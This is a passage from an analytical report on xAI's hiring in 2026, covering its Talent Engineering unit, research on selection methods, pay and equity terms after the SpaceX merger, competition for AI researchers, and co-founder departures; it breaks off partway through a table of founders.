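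*Get a Job at xAI* (2026), an Exponent guide based on recent candidates' accounts, describes exercises such as building a small database, then extending it when the interviewer adds requirements, or writing a missing function in an unfamiliar program without any tests to check it against. Interviewers care more about complete, working code than about the most efficient solution, and one told a candidate that xAI's problems were easier than many other companies'.

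Engineers have no separate interview about values or behaviour, so there is no obvious point at which xAI assesses the "goodness of heart" that Musk says he once undervalued. Exponent also found no fixed set of questions, so two candidates for the same job may face quite different tests. It found no sign of a formal hiring committee. The hiring manager and interviewers give their views, and a decision can follow within days.

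### How well selection methods work

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang, Berry and colleagues (2022), is the most influential recent comparison of selection methods. It re-examines decades of research on how closely each method's scores correlate with later job performance. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a common scale, had the highest average correlation, at 0.42. The average was 0.33 for work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job, 0.31 for tests of general mental ability, and 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

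A correlation of 0.42 is useful but far from decisive. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a candidate who scores in the top half has about a 64 percent chance of performing in the top half. The chance is 56 percent with an unstructured interview and 50 percent with a coin toss.

These figures are lower than the ones psychologists had used since 1998, when Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* reported 0.51 for structured interviews, 0.54 for work samples, 0.51 for mental ability and 0.38 for unstructured interviews. Most of the difference comes from a statistical adjustment. Researchers can usually measure the performance only of people a company hired. If the company hired only high scorers, their scores will be similar, and the test will seem to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants. Researchers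 therefore adjust the correlation upwards.

Sackett and colleagues argued that their predecessors had adjusted the figures far too much. In most of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees, whom the company had chosen in some other way. Such a group has nearly the normal spread of scores and needs little adjustment, unless the original method was very similar to the test. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected that the spread among existing employees can be much narrower than this, and that leaving the figures unadjusted makes good methods look weak. Sackett and colleagues stood by their position in a reply the same year.

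The dispute matters a lot to a company deciding whether to give intelligence tests, but less to xAI, because structured interviews beat unstructured ones in both sets of figures.

Unstructured interviews can feel informative even when they aren't. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had students interview other students and predict their grades. The interviewers also knew each person's earlier grades, and their predictions would have been more accurate if they had relied on those alone. Some interviewees secretly answered at random, and the interviewers still thought they had learned something. An interviewer's "wow" after a 20-minute conversation may be just as unreliable.

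Expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger, Connelly and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of combining information about candidates. A fixed formula predicted job performance more than 50 percent better than overall judgment did, even though the judges included experts who knew the jobs. A gifted engineer questioning another engineer is still plausibly a much better judge than a student guessing at grades, and a free conversation can follow up an unusual answer in a way that a fixed list of questions can't. xAI could keep its experts and have each of them score the same few things separately before anyone discusses the candidate.

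By these standards, xAI's coding exercises are a sensible choice because they are close to work samples, and they would probably work better if every candidate got the same questions. The talent engineer's "intuitive understanding" has the least research support.

### The arithmetic of a rare find

Even an accurate screen can pass more unexceptional people than exceptional ones when exceptional people are rare. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to xAI and 100 of them are exceptional. A loose screen passes 80 percent of the exceptional people and 5 percent of the rest, which gives 80 exceptional people and 495 others. A strict screen passes 50 percent of the exceptional people and 1 percent of the rest. The last row of the table applies the loose screen to 500 people whom a talent engineer found by searching, 100 of them exceptional. All the numbers are invented.

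| Screen | People considered | People who pass | Exceptional people among them | Exceptional people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, on applicants | 10,000 | 575 | 80 (14%) | 20 |
| Strict, on applicants | 10,000 | 149 | 50 (34%) | 50 |
| Loose, on people found by search | 500 | 100 | 80 (80%) | 20 |

The strict screen loses 30 exceptional people whom the loose one would have kept, though it looks more impressive from inside the company because a third of the people who reach an interview are exceptional. To keep those 30, xAI would have to interview 426 more candidates, or about 14 for each extra exceptional person. That seems worthwhile for a company that has billions of dollars and says it wants the best people in the world, provided that its later interviewers can identify the exceptional candidates.

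In the third row, only the pool has changed. The best argument for Talent Engineering's method is that finding a better pool can do more than refining the test. But the comparison overstates the benefit of searching in two ways. It doesn't count exceptional people whom the talent engineer never found. Also, the other 400 people in a searched pool are likely to be very good engineers who fall just short of exceptional, so more of them will pass. If 20 percent of them pass instead of 5 percent, only half of the people who pass are exceptional.

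The loose screen is also much better than anything in the research. If "exceptional" means the top 1 percent of performers and scores follow a bell curve, a screen as good as the average structured interview would catch about 31 of the 100 when passing the same 575 people. One as good as the average unstructured interview would catch about 14, and a lottery would catch about 6. Catching 80 would take a correlation of about 0.8 between scores and performance, nearly twice the best average that Sackett and colleagues found for any single method.

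Those estimates go beyond what the research supports. Most of the studies covered ordinary jobs and measured performance by supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor using a five-point scale can't separate a very good engineer from the best in the world. Performance also may not follow a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, studied more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes and found that in most groups a small minority accounted for a large share of the output. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) responded in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that such lopsided results come largely from how researchers measure performance, for instance by counting prizes and other rare successes.

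If O'Boyle and Aguinis's findings hold for AI engineers, xAI loses more with each exceptional person it misses, which is another reason to keep the first screen loose. Nobody has shown that intuition works any better for identifying the very best candidates. There is less research on selecting them, whether by Musk's methods or by structured interviews.

### The apology of March 2026

On 13 March 2026, a day after writing that xAI had not been built right, Musk posted that many talented people had been "declined an offer or even an interview" there over the past few years, and apologized. NDTV quotes him as saying that he and Akis, of Talent Engineering, were going through "the company interview history" and "reaching back out to promising candidates".

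Musk's apology included people who were refused an interview, but the review seems to leave them out, because an interview history, taken literally, contains only people who were interviewed. Reports of the review differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, describes a search through rejected applications, while Entrepreneur describes a search for people who had come close to being hired. Searching rejected applications would be a far bigger job. In the invented example, the loose screen rejects 9,425 people, of whom 20 are exceptional, so a reviewer would have to read about 470 files to find each exceptional candidate.

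Reading the same files in the same way would also tend to repeat the same mistakes. The review would work best where Musk and Akis had new information, such as what a candidate had built since. People whom xAI turned down for reasons other than ability are another promising group. According to Exponent, the company attributed some rejections to "a shift in prioritization of open roles". If that was the real reason, those candidates might have done well in every interview.

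Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Dipping Into the Rejected Candidates Pile* suggests that xAI began the review either because it recognised that its hiring process was wrong or because it had run out of first choices and was turning to the backups. Both could be true. The call for physicists without AI experience two months later fits either explanation, since a company might widen its search to correct faulty screening or because it is short of people.

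Nobody has reported a result from the review. Entrepreneur recalled it in May but didn't say how many people had been contacted or hired, and no one has said publicly that they got a job at xAI because of it. Musk and Akis may have hired some of these people quietly, and a good engineer whom xAI rejected in 2024 may well have had a better job by 2026.

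## What candidates are offered

To persuade good engineers to leave their current jobs, xAI's talent engineers can offer salary, shares, a lot of computing power, a grand mission and the chance to work with Musk. Some candidates value working with Musk more than money, while others would strongly prefer not to work with him.

### Salaries

The salary of up to $240,000 that made headlines in January 2026 is for a recruiter, and the engineers that person recruits can earn much more. *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an xAI listing of 29 April, offers up to $600,000 for work on post-training, the stage that turns a raw AI model into a usable product. Another xAI listing, which had closed by late October and already used the company's newest name, SpaceXSI, offered the same maximum for training models. Chang's *Careers at xAI*, a guide on a jobs site, also gives a range for engineers who work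 on Grok's voice.

| Job | Date of listing | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| Talent engineer | October 2025 | $120,000–$240,000 |
| Technical recruiter | February 2026 | $130,000–$210,000 |
| Engineer, post-training | April 2026 | $180,000–$600,000 |
| Engineer, training software | July 2026 | $180,000–$440,000 |
| Engineer, voice | Undated | $150,000–$450,000 |
| Engineer, model training | Closed by October 2026 | $180,000–$600,000 |

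The salary range for talent engineers starts lower and ends higher than the range for ordinary recruiters. This fits the job requirements, since xAI asks only the recruiters for years of experience. The midpoints of the two ranges differ by only $10,000, so the "elite unit" is not paid much more than the ordinary recruiters, at least in salary.

A range as wide as $180,000 to $600,000 gives a candidate little idea of what to expect. In two listings of 25 June, both titled simply "Member of Technical Staff", xAI offers narrower ranges of $324,000 to $396,000 and $180,000 to $220,000. Each range extends 10 percent either side of a round number ($360,000 and $200,000), so xAI had probably settled on a rough salary for each job before advertising it.

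### How the equity works

The salaries exclude equity, which can be worth more. xAI doesn't state in its listings how much equity it gives. The general terms are in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

SpaceX pays staff mainly in stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs). An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it pays off only if the market price rises above that price. An RSU is a promise of a share later, and it keeps some value as long as the share does. Employees earn both gradually, a process called vesting. On one of SpaceX's schedules, a quarter of the RSUs vest after a year and the rest vest in installments every three months until the end of the fourth year. On another, the first eighth vests after six months. Some options take six years to vest.

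Suppose xAI offers an engineer $800,000 in RSUs when the share price is $200, which comes to 4,000 RSUs. On the first schedule, the engineer gets 1,000 shares after a year and 250 more every quarter for three years. Someone who leaves after eleven months gets none. If the price falls to $127, the whole award is worth about $510,000, or $290,000 less than the engineer expected.

A lower share price gives the next recruit more shares, though. An $800,000 award at $127 comes to about 6,300 RSUs, over 2,000 more than the first engineer received for the same job. New staff can therefore hold larger awards than colleagues who joined before the price fell, and the company may have to give those colleagues more shares to keep them.

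The drawback of equity in a private company is that staff may be unable to sell it. In March 2023 X gave all its employees RSUs that would vest only if the company was sold or went public. X removed that condition in 2025. SpaceX treated its staff better before it went public by regularly buying back their shares. In 2025 it paid current and former employees $522 million for shares.

### From xAI shares to SpaceX shares

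When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Unvested RSUs and options converted at the same rate, so a recent recruit did not have to start vesting again. SpaceX split each of its shares into five in May, which brings the rate to about 0.72.

Staff who held xAI shares, or vested options or RSUs, could take cash instead of SpaceX shares, at $75.46 per xAI share, the price investors had paid in the January funding round. An employee with 10,000 xAI shares could choose between $754,600 and what became 7,165 SpaceX shares. The shares were the better choice if SpaceX's price stayed above about $105.

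The price was above $105 on every date in the table below. Landymore gives the prices up to July, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) gives the two latest.

| Date in 2026 | Price of a SpaceX share | Value of the 7,165 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Flotation, June | $135 | $967,000 |
| Opening day | $150 | $1,075,000 |
| Peak, a few days later | Above $200 | Above $1,433,000 |
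| Mid-July | $131 | $939,000 |
| 28 October | $145.23 | $1,041,000 |
| 27 November | $127.44 | $913,000 |

The employee who kept the shares was about $158,000 ahead of the one who took cash, but those shares were worth over $500,000 less than at their peak.

How well a recruit has done financially depends mostly on when they joined. In 2025 SpaceX and the companies it now owns granted about 74 million RSUs, worth an average of $54.84 each at the time. By late November 2026 their value had more than doubled, but awards that xAI priced near the June peak had lost over a third of their value. New recruits get shares at the market price of a company already worth well over a trillion dollars, so they are much less likely to make a fortune than xAI's first employees were. But they can look up what their shares are worth and sell them after they vest.

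### When staff can sell

People who held shares before SpaceX's flotation could not sell them straight away. Existing owners usually agree to such a restriction, called a lock-up, to keep heavy selling from pushing down the price. SpaceX's basic lock-up lasts 180 days but ends in stages. According to Quartz (2026), holders could sell up to 20 percent of their eligible shares after the company's first quarterly results, and a further 7 percent on each of five later dates. Another 28 percent followed the next set of results. The rest had to wait until the lock-up ended, which Carter (2026), in *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*, puts at the close of trading on 8 December.

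Holders could have sold another 10 percent in August if the share price had been at least $175.50, 30 percent above the flotation price. The price was $131 in mid-July, so it very probably missed that target. Staff got their first chance to sell just after the shares fell more than 8 percent in late trading on 4 August, following the results. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026), the shares fell because SpaceX was spending billions more on equipment and buildings than analysts had expected.

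Tax makes a lock-up riskier. In the United States, employees owe income tax on the value of RSUs when they receive the shares. If the price falls before they can sell, they are still taxed on the earlier, higher value. SpaceX reduced this risk by letting staff sell enough shares during the lock-up to cover the tax.

The lock-up matters much less to someone who joined after the flotation. Under the vesting schedules described above, an engineer who started in July 2026 would have no shares to sell until January 2027 at the earliest, after the 180-day lock-up has ended.

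### What xAI's equity costs

SpaceX reports stock pay separately for its AI business, which includes X as well as xAI. The cost rose from $16 million in 2024 to $1,063 million in 2025, but $588 million of the 2025 figure came from X's decision to drop the condition on its old stock awards. Without that amount, the increase is about 30-fold.

Stock pay then reached $378 million in the first three months of 2026, nearly eight times the figure for the same months of 2025. The AI business had revenue of $818 million in that quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), so its stock pay equaled about 46% of its revenue. The AI business accounted for well over half of SpaceX's total stock pay.

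The AI business's stock pay per engineer can't be calculated from SpaceX's total headcount. The company had more than 22,000 full-time employees at the end of March, but that figure includes the people who build rockets and satellites.

These costs are also recorded later than the offers are made, because accountants spread the cost of an award over the years in which it vests. At the end of 2025 the company had yet to record $4.8 billion in award costs across all its businesses. Most people who hold these awards will lose some money if they leave early, and a rival that wants to hire them has to make up the loss.

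### Offers from rivals

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had tried to poach his employees with "giant" signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, later denied the figure at a company meeting, Shibu reported.

Neither man was neutral. Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate, and Bosworth was talking to employees who would have been annoyed to hear that newcomers were getting $100 million. They may also have been counting different things. A recruit gets a signing bonus for joining, but a $100 million package of shares that vests over four years is worth $25 million a year, and only if the recruit stays.

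xAI could hardly have matched such bonuses for more than a few people. An engineer at the top of its published range would need about 167 years to earn $100 million in salary. Its AI business's entire stock pay for 2025, without the change to X's awards, would have covered fewer than five bonuses of that size. Published ranges are a poor guide to what a company will pay one star, however, and xAI doesn't publish its equity offers.

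The engineers xAI hired from Meta in 2025 left while Meta was supposedly making nine-figure offers. Gulf News wrote in its headline that Musk was luring them, "but not with cash". The engineers may never have received such an offer themselves, but they did leave one of the richest employers in the industry. This evidence is from 2025, and AI pay changes too quickly for it to show what Meta or OpenAI would offer a candidate now.

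### Buying a whole team

A company that can't persuade people to join individually can pay their employer to get them. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion, according to Shibu, to get Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of the chatbot startup Character.AI. It made a similar deal with Windsurf for $2.4 billion in July 2025.

In a deal like the one for Windsurf, the buyer pays the startup for the right to use its technology and hires the people it wants. The startup continues with its remaining staff and customers, and can pay its investors from the licence fee. The buyer gets a group who already work well together, which is an advantage if software engineers are like the stock analysts who kept up their performance only when they moved with colleagues.

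Google's payment for Character.AI works out to $1.35 billion per founder. The price for Windsurf works out to $60 million per person if 40 people count as key staff, or $24 million if 100 do.

The money in these figures goes to the startup and its owners rather than to employees as pay, so a founder with a large stake may become very rich while an engineer who joined last year gets little beyond a new job. The Character.AI figure also attributes Google's whole payment to the two founders, though it may also have covered other staff and rights to the technology. Buyers are often paying partly to keep the team away from a competitor, which has a value separate from the work the team will do.

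### The purchase of Cursor

In mid-August 2026, SpaceX completed a far larger purchase, buying Cursor for $60 billion, about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had last valued it. A partnership the two companies announced in April had given SpaceX an option to buy Cursor, and SpaceX said in June that it would do so. xAI had already hired Milich and Ginsberg from Cursor in March.

The $60 billion purchase is far more than xAI could spend on individual recruits. It equals about 40 years of stock awards across the whole AI business at the early 2026 rate.

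SpaceX's $60 billion bought Cursor's staff along with a successful product, its paying customers and a good reputation among programmers. If Cursor had a hypothetical 1,000 employees, the whole price would come to $60 million per employee. If the other assets were worth $50 billion, the staff cost $10 million each, and if they were worth the full $60 billion, the staff cost nothing. Nobody outside the deal can say how SpaceX divided the price, and it may not have tried, because the product would lose much of its value without the people who improve it.

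Departures are another reason not to take the per-head figure seriously. Pearl, citing The Information, reports that 45 people left Cursor between April and late August. At $60 million each, that would be a loss of $2.7 billion, the price of the whole Character.AI deal. Cursor hired more people than it lost over the same period.

SpaceX plainly wanted Cursor's product as well as its staff. Pearl also cites a Bloomberg report that xAI employees who used AI to write code often chose Claude, made by xAI's competitor Anthropic, over Grok. Hiring a few more engineers might have improved Grok in a year or two, whereas buying Cursor gave SpaceX a coding tool that programmers already liked. Talent Engineering probably wasn't responsible for the purchase, since its published methods are all for recruiting individuals, but its talent engineers can now offer specialists in coding tools a place on an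 established team.

### Computing power, the mission and Musk

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas and may wait weeks for it at a company that doesn't have enough. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has more than 200,000 specialised processors, according to Chang. A researcher who wants to run large experiments might value access to them more than a higher salary elsewhere.

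Axios reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Each monthly payment exceeds the AI business's revenue for the whole first quarter. The contract shows that the machines are valuable, but a sceptical candidate might ask why xAI can spare so many of them. SpaceX calls this excess capacity and plans to look for more such customers. A careful recruit would ask for a specific amount of computing time before signing, because a large total doesn't help someone who has to wait behind others to use it.

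xAI does promise one specific thing in its model-training listing: candidates will "get clarity" on their first project before they receive an offer. That is a sensible promise. It costs xAI nothing, and it spares both sides the engineer who joins to train models and spends six months repairing data pipelines.

xAI also uses its mission to attract candidates. Its stated aim is to understand the universe, and the same listing includes a belief that "truth-seeking AI is the most important and challenging problem" as a basic qualification. SpaceX told investors that its own goal of making life multiplanetary is "the ultimate mission-driven filter and retention tool", and that xAI's mission had strengthened it. As evidence, it cited its leaders' average tenure of 12 years. That average reflects SpaceX's history as a rocket company founded in 2002 and can't describe xAI, which was less than three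 years old when SpaceX bought it and had lost about half its founders.

SpaceX also presents Musk as an attraction, calling him "one of the great visionaries of our generation" in the same filing. A prospectus is partly an advertisement, but Chaplot also made a point of mentioning his work with Musk when he announced his move. An engineer at Google would rarely get that kind of access to the chief executive.

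### Hours, politics and Grok's images

The long hours are the most obvious reason to refuse. Chang quotes reviews from Blind, an app where employees discuss their companies anonymously. Reviewers describe 70 to 80-hour weeks, regular weekend work and frequently changing priorities. One joked that "996", the Chinese term for working nine to nine, six days a week, was for amateurs. Another called xAI the "best place if you are hardcore, worst if you aren't". Reviewers give the company 1.6 out of 5 for work-life balance.

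Anonymous reviewers consistently described long hours at xAI over several months of 2025, including reviewers who like the company. The reviews are not a careful survey, because anonymous reviews attract people with strong feelings and the jobs site picked out the liveliest ones. At 75 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, a salary of $180,000 comes to $48 an hour, compared with $90 an hour for a 40-hour week. Candidates with families may make this comparison early in the recruiting process.

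The effect of Musk's politics on recruiting is harder to measure. His views attract some engineers and put off others, and some people read his 2024 appeal for recruits as a warning to those who disagreed with him. According to Landymore, public enthusiasm for spaceflight had partly protected SpaceX from hostility towards Musk before the merger. xAI had less protection and brought its own controversies to the merged company.

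The worst of these controversies, over Grok's sexualised images of real people, was still growing when the talent engineer listing made the news in January 2026. Grok produced millions of these images. An engineer who joined xAI then could expect friends and future employers to ask about the controversy, and might have to work on Grok. Some candidates will have wanted to help fix the problem, and others will have decided not to reply to the recruiter. Musk and Akis can search xAI's files for good people the company turned down, but those files do not include people who never considered applying.

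## What changes when recruiters report to the chief executive

At most companies, a recruiter who wants to offer a candidate more money, extra computing time or a particular project needs several people to agree. If xAI's talent engineers do report to Musk, they may need only his approval.

### One hire by two routes

Suppose the head of xAI's coding team wants to hire a Google engineer who is asking for a $700,000 salary, but the published range stops at $600,000.

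At a company with an ordinary recruiting department, the head of coding first submits a requisition, a request to fill a post, which finance or a senior executive approves. A recruiter finds an engineer and arranges interviews, and the head of coding decides whether to hire. If the engineer asks for $700,000, the recruiter can't agree to it. Pay specialists compare the figure with what the engineer's future colleagues earn, and a senior executive accepts or refuses it. If another team wants the same engineer, the two team heads try to settle the matter themselves and take it to their shared boss if they can't.

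This is slow, but someone has to notice when, for example, five people already do the same job for $500,000 and will probably find out what the newcomer is paid. Written approvals also let a company check later who agreed to what. In its *Recruiting Optimization Manager* job listing, OpenAI says it wants the foundations of its recruiting to be "efficient, reliable, auditable".

A talent engineer who reports to the chief executive might hear that a Google engineer is restless when the company has no job for them yet. The chief executive can create the job, agree to the salary and choose the team in a single conversation, and the head of coding may hear about it afterwards. Shares are a partial exception, because a company's directors usually have to approve share awards or set limits on what an executive may grant.

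Nobody has described a hire that went through xAI's unit from start to finish, so most of the second route is inference.

| Step | Ordinary department | Unit under the chief executive | Evidence for xAI's unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a post | Team head asks, senior executive approves | Chief executive approves at once | None (inferred) |
| Finding and assessing people | Recruiter searches, team interviews | Talent engineer runs both | xAI's listing |
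| Choosing | Team head | Chief executive can overrule the team head | None (inferred) |
| Pay above the range | Pay specialists, then a senior executive | Chief executive | None (inferred) |
| Two teams want one person | Team heads, then their boss | Chief executive | None (inferred) |
| Reopening a rejection | Recruiter or team head, if anyone | Chief executive and the unit | Musk's post of March 2026 |

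Musk's post is the table's only evidence of the unit's work, and the review he announced in it has led to no known hires.

### Who else reported to Musk

Reporting directly to Musk was fairly common at xAI, although the headlines made it sound rare. The company calls its structure flat, meaning it has few layers of managers. In a chart of xAI's executives updated in November 2025, The Information described Musk's list of direct reports as "often in flux" and said it included several senior engineers and advisers. Manuel Kroiss, who led the first stage of training xAI's models, and Ross Nordeen, Musk's "right-hand operator", both reported to him until they left in March 2026, according to VibeHub Media, which cites Business Insider. Milich and Ginsberg, the recruits from Cursor, were to report to him too.

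At times Musk had dozens of direct reports, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* (April 2026). If he had 36, meeting each for half an hour a week would take 18 hours, which is hard to imagine for a man who runs several companies.

In Patel's interview, Musk says he holds detailed engineering reviews every week, where he hears from everyone who works for his direct reports. He doesn't let them prepare in advance, because he thinks they would flatter him if they did. So an engineer two levels below Musk may speak to him every week, while a direct report whose work is going well hardly sees him. Reporting to Musk gives a talent engineer a claim on his time, but how much they get depends on what other problems need his attention.

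The reporting line may have become more important in April, when Michael Nicolls, a senior Starlink executive, became xAI's president. Before then, most senior people reported to Musk, so a talent engineer and a team head who disagreed about a candidate had the same boss. Afterward, the team head would probably have to go to Nicolls first, while the talent engineer could go straight to Musk, unless the unit also moved under Nicolls.

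### What Musk's backing is worth

The clearest benefit is speed. If three people in turn each need two working days to approve an unusual offer, approval takes six, and a candidate with a rival offer may not wait that long. One conversation with Musk could avoid most of that delay. The saving is much smaller for a normal hire, since ordinary interviewers and managers can already reach a decision within days. It matters when a candidate wants more than the pay range allows or when no suitable post exists, and a unit looking for the best people in the world should often face both problems.

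Musk's authority also helps when a manager blocks a hire. A talent engineer might find a superb candidate, only for the manager to choose a former colleague instead. With Musk's support, the talent engineer could get the decision reversed. But the manager would still assign the new hire's work, and could make the job miserable without openly disobeying Musk. A sensible talent engineer would win the manager over first, which takes up some of the time that Musk's authority saved.

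Leading AI researchers get many messages from recruiters and can ignore most of them. A recruiter who reports to Musk is harder to ignore, and a candidate may reasonably conclude that xAI is serious and can keep its promises. I expect this to work best on people who already admire Musk.

An engineer who dislikes Musk's politics would probably rather hear from a team lead, and xAI loses nothing by letting the team lead make the first contact.

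### Five hours a week

Ten final interviews a week, at 30 minutes each, would take Musk five hours. He told Patel that he reviews the design of Tesla's AI5 chip twice a week, usually for two or three hours. The interviews would therefore take about as much of his week as the chip reviews, not counting time spent reading about the candidates.

Lack of time has limited Musk's role in hiring before. Munis reports that he interviewed the first few thousand people SpaceX hired, until he no longer had time. At five hours of half-hour interviews a week, he would need nearly six years to hire 3,000 people, even if he hired everyone he met. He now relies on his staff to find people who impress them, and his companies have about 200,000 employees.

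Musk could leave interviews and the rest of the work to the unit, read a page about each candidate, and approve ten of them in an hour. Candidates would still have to wait for his approval. If he reviewed requests once a week, the average wait would be three and a half days, and each session he missed would add another week.

Musk says he gives his time to the "limiting factor", whatever is holding a company back, and has no regular meetings with The Boring Company, his tunnelling business, because it is doing well. Hiring was evidently a limiting factor at xAI in March 2026, when he said he was going through the company's interview records himself. If a rocket then blows up on the test stand, his attention may shift to that, and an engineer waiting to hear about pay may well accept another job.

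Relying on one person's taste can also mean rejecting good candidates whom others would hire. Suppose a gifted but awkward engineer has a 50 percent chance of putting off any given interviewer. If three team heads judge the engineer independently and any of them can hire, the chance that all three say no is 12.5 percent, compared with 50 percent if only Musk decides.

The same arithmetic also supports having one judge. A weak candidate with a 10 percent chance of fooling any one interviewer has a 27 percent chance of fooling at least one of three. A single strict judge rejects more weak candidates but also more good ones. Musk apologised in March for losing good candidates, so xAI has some reason to let any of several people approve a hire.

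The unit could also interfere with the regular recruiters' work, since both handle hires from start to finish and xAI doesn't say who takes which jobs. Both might contact the same candidate and quote different pay figures. A workable rule would have talent engineers pursue people they have picked by name and recruiters handle everyone who applies.

By April 2026, xAI had cut several members of its recruiting team, according to Business Insider, which did not say whether any of them were talent engineers.

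### The hiring pause of June 2026

Two months later, on 3 June, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that xAI had paused hiring of AI tutors with specialist skills. Since the start of the year, the company had been recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians to improve Grok's answers on subjects from taxes to humour.

Bhowmik (2026) summarises the Bloomberg report in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* and writes that the pause was not expected to be permanent. Bloomberg's sources said that applications had overwhelmed the human resources department, which was struggling to process new candidates. Bloomberg also suggested that the pause might mark a change in how xAI develops its technology, so the backlog may not fully explain it.

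In September 2025 xAI laid off at least 500 of the 1,500 people on the team that trains Grok, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Many were generalists. xAI announced it would instead expand its specialist tutors "by 10x", Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* reports. Further layoffs in early March 2026 went beyond the training team.

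Rival companies mostly recruit such workers through outside contractors, but xAI was hiring its own, so its staff had to handle the applications. The applicants were also hard to compare. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* describes a search for traders and credit analysts to teach Grok about distressed investing and mortgage-backed securities, and few people in human resources can tell a good distressed-debt analyst from a mediocre one.

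A backlog of applications builds up quickly. If 1,000 applications arrive each week and the staff can process 800, after 20 weeks 4,000 are waiting, which is five weeks' work. Pausing new applications lets the staff catch up. Musk's authority to approve hires would do little to help, because the backlog comes from having too few people to read applications.

The pause may have been short or incomplete. *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (Liang, 2026) reported a new recruitment drive only five days after the Bloomberg story. On the same day, an internal note named Garabedian, the Starlink engineer, as the new head of the tutor team.

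Tutors are very different from the people Talent Engineering is meant to find. xAI's *Business Expert* (2026), a listing for a human resources specialist, offers $45 to $100 an hour for remote work. xAI needs hundreds of such people, too many for Musk to interview himself. At ten a week, 1,000 tutors would take him almost two years. There is no report that talent engineers helped hire tutors, so the backlog is poor evidence of how well the unit does its own work.

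The backlog is still a little awkward for xAI, which wrote that the unit would help in "rapidly scaling the hiring of exceptional people" and would build systems for any hiring need. In June the company lacked a system for sorting thousands of specialist applications. The backlog could also have delayed the unit's own recruits. If the same department prepares contracts and checks references for everyone, an engineer whom Musk had approved could still spend two weeks waiting for the paperwork. It is unknown whether that happened.

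### Meta and OpenAI

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further than having recruiters report to him and did much of the recruiting himself. He invited leading researchers to his homes and set up a group chat called "Recruiting Party" with other Meta executives, according to Quartz, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Zuckerberg had cooked soup and hand-delivered it to OpenAI researchers he wanted to hire. Chen also said that Meta had tried to recruit half of his direct reports, according to Fortune (2025).

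*Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) reports that Meta signed the four in late June 2025. *Meta Tried Poaching Talent Largely Unsuccessfully, Says OpenAI Exec* (Benzinga, 2025) reports that Chen considered the campaign largely unsuccessful, though he had every reason to play down OpenAI's losses. Chen also admitted that he had started sending soup, preferably from a Michelin-starred restaurant, to people he hoped to recruit from Meta, presumably because he thought a personal gesture could help.

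The effect of Zuckerberg's attention is hard to separate from that of Meta's money, because researchers got both at once. His approach was at least practical, since Quartz puts the new research group at roughly 50 people and a chief executive can find an evening for each of them.

OpenAI was hiring on a much larger scale. In 2026 it reportedly planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. Over a full year, that means adding about 67 people a week, not counting replacements for those who leave. In June it appointed Liz Wamai as head of recruiting. She had spent more than three years at Netflix and had earlier recruited for Meta and Bloomberg.

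Wamai is a career recruiter, but OpenAI has also tried putting technical people in charge of hiring, so xAI was not alone in thinking that engineers might make good recruiters. In July 2025 OpenAI's head of recruiting was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led its work on catastrophic AI risks and then spent three months writing code every day as an intern, according to OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025). Arvind KC, who became chief people officer in February 2026 with hiring among his responsibilities, also has an engineering background, according to OpenAI's *Arvind KC appointed Chief People Officer* (2026).

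OpenAI also advertises a job that closely resembles the talent engineer's. Its *Principal Recruiter, Strategic AI Talent* would pursue well-known researchers and other candidates who don't fit the standard process, sometimes before there is a post for them. The work can include confidential approaches and specially designed assessments. The pay is $216,000 to $240,000 plus equity, and the top of the range matches xAI's.

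This recruiter works with OpenAI's head of research recruiting and advises leaders on what to offer candidates. A company can evidently give a few candidates special treatment without having the recruiter report to the chief executive. Such a recruiter may wait longer for approval of an unusual offer, but can continue the rest of the search when the chief executive is busy.

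## Who left, and where xAI stood by late 2026

xAI's co-founders were leaving while the company was advertising for someone to find the best engineers in the world. Of the eleven people who started xAI with Musk, three left in 2024 and 2025, and the other eight had left by 28 March 2026.

### The eleven founders

*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) covers the first six departures, and *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (The Next Web, 2026) covers most of the others. A dash in the table means that neither article gives a reason.

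| Founder | Role or background | Left | Reported reason or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Ran infrastructure | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Came from Google | February 2025 | — |
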